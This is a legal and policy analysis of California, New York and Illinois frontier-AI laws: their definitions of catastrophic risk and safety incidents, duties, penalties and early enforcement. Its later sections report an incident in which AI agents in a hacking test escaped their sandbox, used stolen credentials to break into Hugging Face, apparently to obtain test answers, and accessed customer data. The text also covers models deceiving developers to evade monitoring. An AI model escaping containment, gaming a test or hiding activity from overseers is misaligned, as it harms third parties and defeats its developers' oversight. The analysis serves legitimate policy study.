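Colorado's AI law provides a comparison for judging whether catastrophic-risk language was unusually durable. The law, passed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in any state. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and created a duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

That duty never took effect. Colorado first postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that requires notices, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions, according to Davis Wright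 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

A week after Polis signed the repeal, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315. This is only weak evidence that language about catastrophe was much easier to keep than language about discrimination, because Colorado is one state and the laws differed in more than vocabulary. Colorado's original act affected employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals throughout the state, many of whom had never written an AI policy. The catastrophic-risk laws put their main duties on a few very large companies, most of which already published safety frameworks. Federal opposition to Colorado's law was also more specific. Trump's December order told the Federal Trade Commission to examine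 whether state laws against bias force models to produce false results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The two fields look more alike when compared by duties instead of terms. Colorado dropped a duty to prevent discrimination but kept a duty to inform people, much as New York dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models but kept a duty to publish safety plans. But Colorado abandoned the concept of algorithmic discrimination altogether, according to Alston & Bird (2026), while New York replaced one term for very large harm with another.

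## What the terms legally require in the three state laws

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "catastrophic risk", and a risk must meet every condition in it. A model that evaded control would therefore not qualify if the likely harm was small. Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of SB 53 could suggest otherwise, because it lists the casualty figure and the dangerous kinds of behaviour as separate items.

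### The definition, condition by condition

California's definition of catastrophic risk begins with the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", but the law defines neither adjective. Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected it, and material if it is serious enough to affect a decision. The definition sets no minimum probability, so a developer that puts the chance of a disaster at one in 100,000 has to decide for itself whether that risk is material, at least until a court decides.

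The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A company can therefore create a catastrophic risk before it releases a model, for instance by storing a dangerous one on poorly secured computers. The company's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the main cause.

The harm must reach one of two thresholds: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage to property and loss of it worth over $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack with 45 casualties and $900 million of damage meets neither threshold. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which would include data, but it is less clear whether a company's lost sales count.

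All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

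The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds to the last item a condition that the evasion must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, that phrase is part of the separate definition of a critical safety incident.

The definition excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from sources other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would not count, however many people it killed. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

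### Testing the definition on hypothetical cases

If a frontier model acting without supervision killed 200 people over a year in 200 unconnected events, the definition would not cover the deaths, because no single incident would have more than one casualty. The July 2025 draft, which MultiState quoted, included the words "scheme, or course of conduct", and their removal suggests that legislators meant to leave such cases out.

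If a model that had escaped its developer's control sent one harmful command to 200 hospitals in the same minute, and one patient died in each, a court could reasonably find a single incident with 200 deaths. The acts do not define "incident", so the ruling might depend on whether the judge gave more weight to the common cause or to the separate locations.

Next, suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a payment network, approves each step, and causes $3 billion of damage. The attack almost certainly falls outside the definition because a human closely supervised it. Arguing that the criminal tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards would not help, because the definition requires the model to evade control, and here it followed its user's instructions.

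If the criminal had typed one instruction and the model had then taken the network down on its own, the attack would probably count. Many real attacks could fall between these two cases, with people approving a few important steps, and the acts don't define "meaningful." Oddly, the more carefully criminals supervise a model, the weaker the case that its hacking ability is a catastrophic risk. The weapons item has no such condition, so the risk would still count even if a person directed the model at every step in making a nerve agent.

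If a model repeats a recipe for a poison from a chemistry textbook and someone uses it to kill 100 people, the exclusion for public information applies. It might not apply if the model combined facts from dozens of papers, corrected the user's mistakes and adapted the method to the equipment in a garage. Each fact might be public, but nothing "substantially similar" to the whole would be available elsewhere. The exclusion also covers only information that a model outputs, so it would not apply to a model that attacked a bank on its own using a publicly known software flaw.

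The definition's largest omission is unintended accidents. If an electricity company let a model run part of its grid and the model destroyed $2 billion of equipment by mistake, the accident would probably not count. The model would not have helped anyone build a weapon, attacked a computer system or evaded control. Nor would its conduct clearly be a crime if a human had done the same, since murder, extortion and theft generally require a guilty state of mind. The definition relies on this comparison with human crimes but does not explain how to judge a model's intentions.

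### What counts as a critical safety incident

"Catastrophic risk" concerns what might happen. The companion term, "critical safety incident", mostly concerns what has happened, and it covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
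- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

One injury is enough to require a report under the items on stolen weights and loss of control. The developer in the case of the 200 separate deaths might have to report each death if it resulted from a loss of control, even though none was a catastrophe.

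Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the deception clause therefore decides whether an early warning is reportable at all. A developer does not have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to check for it. It must report other deception only if the risk has materially increased, and because it makes that judgment itself, it has some room to conclude that the risk has not.

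Other early warnings fall outside the definition. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of a frontier model, these acts would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. The developer would also not have to report that a model had broken into another company's computers and read its files, unless the model had deceived the developer in the process or the damage was enormous.

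The item on materialised risks is ambiguous too. An attack with a model-designed pathogen could threaten thousands of people but injure only three. A developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised, because the harm stayed below the threshold. A regulator could answer that the danger was real and caused the three injuries. The developer's reading fits the definition better, but incident reports are meant to let officials learn from events before a worse one happens, and the regulator's reading serves that purpose.

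### Which duty depends on which term

Most of the duties in the acts depend on the term "catastrophic risk" for their content. The table shows California's duties. New York and Illinois impose nearly all of the same ones, but New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

| Duty | Which developers | Term it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
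| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Frontier model |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Critical safety incident, which partly depends on catastrophic risk |
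| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel | Catastrophic risk and critical safety incident |
| Make no false or misleading statements about the danger | All frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |

A transparency report includes basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The only basic facts related to danger are any general restrictions on the model's use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

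A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including models the public may never see. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the company chooses in California but the regulator must agree to in New York and Illinois. The developer's framework must also cover the chance that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

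The ban on false statements is less prominent than the framework but may be easier to enforce. It applies to any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not just those in the required documents. A chief executive could violate the ban by telling an interviewer that a model could not help with biological weapons, knowing that tests had shown it could. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

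California's whistleblower chapter defines both terms more widely, covering foundation models rather than just frontier models, so an employee can report danger from a smaller model that the rest of the act does not regulate. But the chapter protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

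A covered employee in California can sue over retaliation for making a report and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois also bans retaliation, but its act sets no fine for it and rules out private lawsuits under the act. An employee there would probably need the state's older Whistleblower Act to get a remedy.

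### Following one's own plan

A frontier AI framework must describe how a large frontier developer approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The developer must then follow its framework. None of the three acts sets a maximum level of risk or requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model.

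The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The group adds that a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant.

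California's act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no such protocols would arguably not be a framework. A short document with weak safeguards would probably still satisfy the act. New York's act makes an empty document harder to defend, because it requires a description "in detail".

The group's claim that companies can abandon their promises is better supported. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not require the justification to be a good one, and a company may stop using a safeguard before the public learns of the change.

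The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, regardless of what they had promised. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, it would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that the bill did not go far enough and that developers should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their models cause even if they had been careful.

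Suppose a company decides not to install a safety filter that costs $2 million a year and would lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%, and the disaster happens. Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage whether or not it installed the filter. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court asks whether a careful company would have installed it. Under the three acts in force or about to take effect, the state can penalise the decision only if the company's framework had promised the filter or the company had misled people about it.

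### Deadlines, regulators and audits

The acts differ more in how officials find out about problems than in what counts as one.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief |
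| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
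| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| First official summary of incidents due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, so the event must already meet one of the four descriptions of such an incident. A developer that noticed a user planning a poison attack would not have to warn anyone under this rule, because no incident would have occurred yet.

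The penalty clauses in all three acts refer only to large frontier developers, so the penalties do not apply to smaller ones. None of the acts explains how to count violations. A company that ignored the same promise for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100, so its total penalty could be far higher than the stated maximum.

Registration is the requirement closest to a licence. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only owners, addresses and contacts, and the regulator cannot refuse it on the ground that a model is dangerous. A company that failed to file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as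 "large".

Illinois's audits address a different weakness, which is that it is hard to know whether a company has done what it promised. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor could report that a developer skipped a promised test, but would have no legal basis for failing a developer because its framework promised few tests.

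The New York State Senate's text lets the state's new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, such as information about what a company did after an incident. The regulators in the other two states lack this power. With it, New York could require more disclosure without another vote in the legislature, though the clause does not mention limits on risk.

All three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. Illinois will accept only a federal system that also requires outside audits. OpenAI had asked California for a broader exemption, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the state to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with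 a federal agency. California's enacted law covers federal laws, regulations and guidance, but not the EU code.

### Does the term have any force?

Critics of the acts object first to companies' freedom to set their own thresholds. The statute defines a catastrophe, but each company decides which capabilities would bring a model close to causing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework whose developer counts an outcome as catastrophic only if its effects are "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible". The same developer bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Both tests are harder to meet than the statute's, which requires 51 casualties and a material contribution. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so a company that used only the narrower tests might not comply,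 but it could still set a high threshold for deciding that a model is dangerous.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common measure, expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The method separates harm that would happen without AI from the additional harm AI makes possible, then links the result to indicators such as benchmark scores. By this measure, a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths (10 expected deaths) is worse than a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths (six expected deaths). Under the state definition, both are catastrophic risks if they are material, but the definition doesn't help a company decide which to reduce first. The California and New York laws require companies to describe their mitigations and carry out the ones they describe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* overstates this requirement by describing the laws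 as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks.

Critics also object to California's unexplained casualty figure of 50. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that California's numbers are consistent with the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disasters. This makes the figure look less strange, but there is no evidence that California's drafters consulted the Chinese plan. The objection also has limited force because the exact number matters mainly after an event, when a company has to decide whether a catastrophic risk has materialised. Nobody can predict whether a future attack would kill 49 people or 51, so a developer that takes pathogens seriously will write much the same framework with a threshold of 50 or 100.

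The lack of private lawsuits is a more serious weakness. Only an attorney general can seek the main penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits based on violations of their acts. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that relying on the attorney general creates a bottleneck, because the office also handles consumer protection, antitrust, environmental law and civil rights. It gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI oversight. These scores are judgments based on the paper's own framework, but the paper is right to object that companies have to state what they do without having to prove that it works.

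Supporters answer that the acts make safety promises binding, because a state can now seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that ignores its own safety policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

This is a good reason to expect companies to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are hard to breach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate". Publication puts some pressure on companies to be specific, but less where they redact. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what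 they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

### The term in a negligence case

The definition might have its greatest effect in lawsuits brought under other laws. All three acts preserve remedies under those laws, so a victim's family could use a company's published documents as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, and Wiener summed up his July 2025 amendments on social media with the words "No liability". Brookings's claim that the catastrophic-risk standard turns debates about AI safety into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

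To win such a claim, a family generally has to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused the harm. The definition could help most in showing that the harm was foreseeable. A company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a frontier model to help with a biological attack when three legislatures had named that danger and the company's own framework had assessed it.

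*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product cases already accept internal safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what a company knew. It compares AI safety logs to tugboat radios. Once radios could warn of storms, tugboat operators had a duty to use them, even if most of the industry did not. By the same reasoning, a developer whose own assessment reveals a serious danger has a duty to act on it. If courts accept the comparison, negligence law could impose part of the duty to reduce risk that the three acts leave out.

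Published frameworks could also protect companies. Transformer suggests that they would help judges and juries decide what counts as an industry standard or reasonable care. If most developers publish similar, modest safeguards, a company that followed them would look careful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will cite compliance with industry standards as evidence that they were not reckless. This defence is limited because, as in the tugboat example, an entire industry can be careless.

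*The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions a formula that some scholars use for negligence, though others dispute it. Behaviour is negligent if

P × L > B

where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the benefit of taking the risk, or the cost of avoiding it. In the example of the $2 million filter, the reduction in probability is 0.9 percentage points and the loss is $1 billion, so the filter would prevent $9 million of expected harm a year. A company that refused to pay for it would look negligent. The statutory definition supplies a minimum size for L but nothing about P, which the parties would have to establish from tests, expert witnesses and the company's own assessments.

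Causation may be the hardest part. If a terrorist used a cleverly worded prompt to get past a model's safeguards, the developer could argue that this deliberate act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would limit this defence to sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. The phrase "materially contribute" in the definition suggests that legislators regarded a model as a real cause even when a person misused it, but a court deciding a negligence claim would apply its own test for causation.

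The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, several companies may share responsibility, and much information about how they manage risk is not public. Frameworks and transparency reports will make some of that information available, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the states' public-records laws, so a plaintiff would need to get them through the court case. New York's legislators seem to have expected such cases, since their act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm.

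## How the terms have been used since California's law took effect

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so the only record of how companies and officials use the shared definition of catastrophic risk comes from California. Companies have written the term into their safety documents. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking the law, but no penalty under the act has become public. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and the state concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. When California sued OpenAI in November, the title page of its complaint cited two older laws rather than SB 53.

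### What companies published

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan under SB 53, on 19 December 2025. The plan covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and sabotage by AI systems, and Anthropic uses tiers to rate models' capabilities in these areas. OpenAI published its document for the act, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

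It is harder to tell which other companies have complied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But those policies are voluntary, and some of the twelve may fall below the act's thresholds for revenue or compute.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written for both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and it calls both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks "systemic". Its four risk categories are the four that the EU code specifies. It describes loss of control by combining the EU code's wording, about people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, with California's list of crimes. A company that must satisfy both laws has good reason to merge their terms, which legislators in California and the EU defined separately.

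OpenAI gives "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in losses as an example of severe harm, leaving out the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's example. The omission may be careless shorthand, since OpenAI states elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them. The California State Assembly also left out injuries when it summarised the bill as covering risks of "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

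These figures play little part in how OpenAI measures risk. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help that is no better than public resources, or helps with known methods of attack | Lets small groups automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
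| Biological and chemical weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without people |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so that a new model doesn't look harmless merely because last year's model was almost as dangerous. SB 53's exclusion for public information has a similar safeguard.

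None of the tiers corresponds to an estimated number of deaths or amount of damage, which is understandable because nobody can reliably derive a casualty figure from a test score. As a result, the company's tiers guide its decisions more than the statute's numbers do. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", and it sets out none for harmful manipulation.

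OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it acknowledges "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Anthropic has been more willing to adopt the statutory term. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it recommended a definition in line with SB 53's but a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's (Anthropic, 2026).

### Accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first known accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered the safeguards against misalignment in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that these safeguards were necessary only if a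 model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

SB 53 makes companies follow their own rules, so a dispute over what a rule means could determine whether a company broke the law. A court could interpret the ambiguity against OpenAI because it wrote the document. It could also find OpenAI's reading reasonable, in which case the vague wording would have protected the company.

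In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in all. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although all three came out after its May framework. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

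OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which weakens the complaint about missing tiers. The missing assessment of loss of control is more serious. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by the model's release; otherwise, it may have failed to follow its framework.

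### What the incident reports will show

Nobody outside government can count the critical safety incidents that companies have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, because the reports are confidential. The companies' summaries of risks from internal use are also confidential.

The first official account is due from January 2027, when the office must start sending the Legislature and the governor a yearly report. The report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about only those critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The act does not require a public summary of the internal risk assessments, so they may stay secret indefinitely. The Attorney General must produce a separate yearly report on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

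A low number in the first report could therefore mean either that frontier models had caused little trouble or that most of the trouble fell outside the definition. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office does not have to review them.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how the models escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets.

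The table applies the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 to the break-in.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, causing death or injury | No; it injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not; the models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but no reported harm came close to the threshold |
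| Loss of control causing death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody suffered an injury |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower. It covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not clearly excuse the company from reporting deception during that test.

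OpenAI's better argument is that the models may not have deceived it. Exploiting a flaw in a network gets around a control, but it is not necessarily deception. The use of stolen credentials deceived Hugging Face, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. The case for a duty to report would be much stronger if investigators found that the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

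Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. They were probably right. Legislators deliberately gave up some early warnings to pass the law, SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists the bill's late changes, which include reducing some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

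An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but this doesn't show whether it filed a report under SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to amend the act to "expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also linked the request to the break-in. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong but that his work was not finished. By September he was calling the choice of SB 53 over the broader SB 1047 a mistake.

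Another part of SB 53 might apply even though the break-in injured nobody. OpenAI says in its framework that it runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outside connections, and monitors its systems continuously. If OpenAI failed to do this, the state could seek a penalty without showing that a critical safety incident took place. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the models and that the isolation failed. It could also point out that its risk-assessment process applies mainly to released models, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

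### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes the subpoena as a demand for more detail about model security and risks. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

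The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI created one by exposing anyone with an internet-connected computer to its experiments.

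Neither claim depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The word "catastrophic" appears once in the complaint's opening pages, in a quotation from current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The state's lawyers use "loss of control" themselves, without tying it to a number of casualties.

SB 53 could still play a secondary role in the case, even though the act isn't listed on the title page. The ban on "unlawful" practices generally lets the state treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition, so a broken promise in OpenAI's framework could support a claim. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits, though "internal policies" could mean documents other than the published framework.

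The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is asking the court to order the defendants to end the practices, abate the nuisance, surrender profits, and each pay $2,500 for every violation. SB 53 provides only for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. One defendant would have to violate the Unfair Competition Law 400 times to owe $1 million, which is plausible if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

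According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that SB 53's reporting system had not made public. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. SB 53 required OpenAI to report an incident only if it caused an injury or otherwise met the law's definition of a reportable incident.

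No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the break-in. In the complaint, California accuses the company of withholding details of the other incidents from investigators.

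The state argues that the attack was foreseeable, citing nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Lawyers could use frontier AI frameworks in the same way.

### What the Carnegie Endowment recommended

Six days before the suit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by lead writer Scott Singer and others on putting SB 53 into practice. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and call it a critical first step.

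The paper lists several open questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. According to the paper, California's early answers are likely to shape the state's approach for years. It also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

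Some of the writers had a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the state working group that first proposed "trust, but verify", and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These experts were mostly sympathetic, but they still concluded that the state needed better information about serious incidents. Their conclusion supports the criticism that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

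They are more generous about verification, saying that the approach lets government bodies check companies' claims. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", leaving enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports this criticism, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services reports but no power to inspect a company or test a model. The events of 2026 also support it, since the known accusations came from a non-profit comparing public documents, and OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

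### Unenforced or unenforceable?

No penalty under SB 53 has become public, but the reasons differ by duty. The clause on catastrophic risks that materialise has not yet applied, because no known incident has come near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the lack of penalties under it is little evidence of whether it would work.

California could enforce the duty to follow a framework now, without waiting for a disaster. The documents in the dispute over OpenAI's missing assessments are public. Attorney General Bonta may be holding back because he considers the evidence weak or the older laws more useful, or because his staff are still learning the field. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that he was "beefing up" his office's expertise. A successful case would establish that companies can break this law by ignoring their own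 promises, but it would not address promises too vague to enforce.

The state cannot penalise a company under SB 53 for failing to report a loss of control that injures nobody, unless the event also involved deception or very large damage. More staff and better evidence would not change that, or extend the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" to disinformation, environmental damage or discrimination, which critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) wanted it to cover.

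The Department of Technology's yearly review of the act's definitions covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act requires no such review of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the Legislature itself would have to address the reporting gap.

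## Bills in Congress and federal attempts to override state laws

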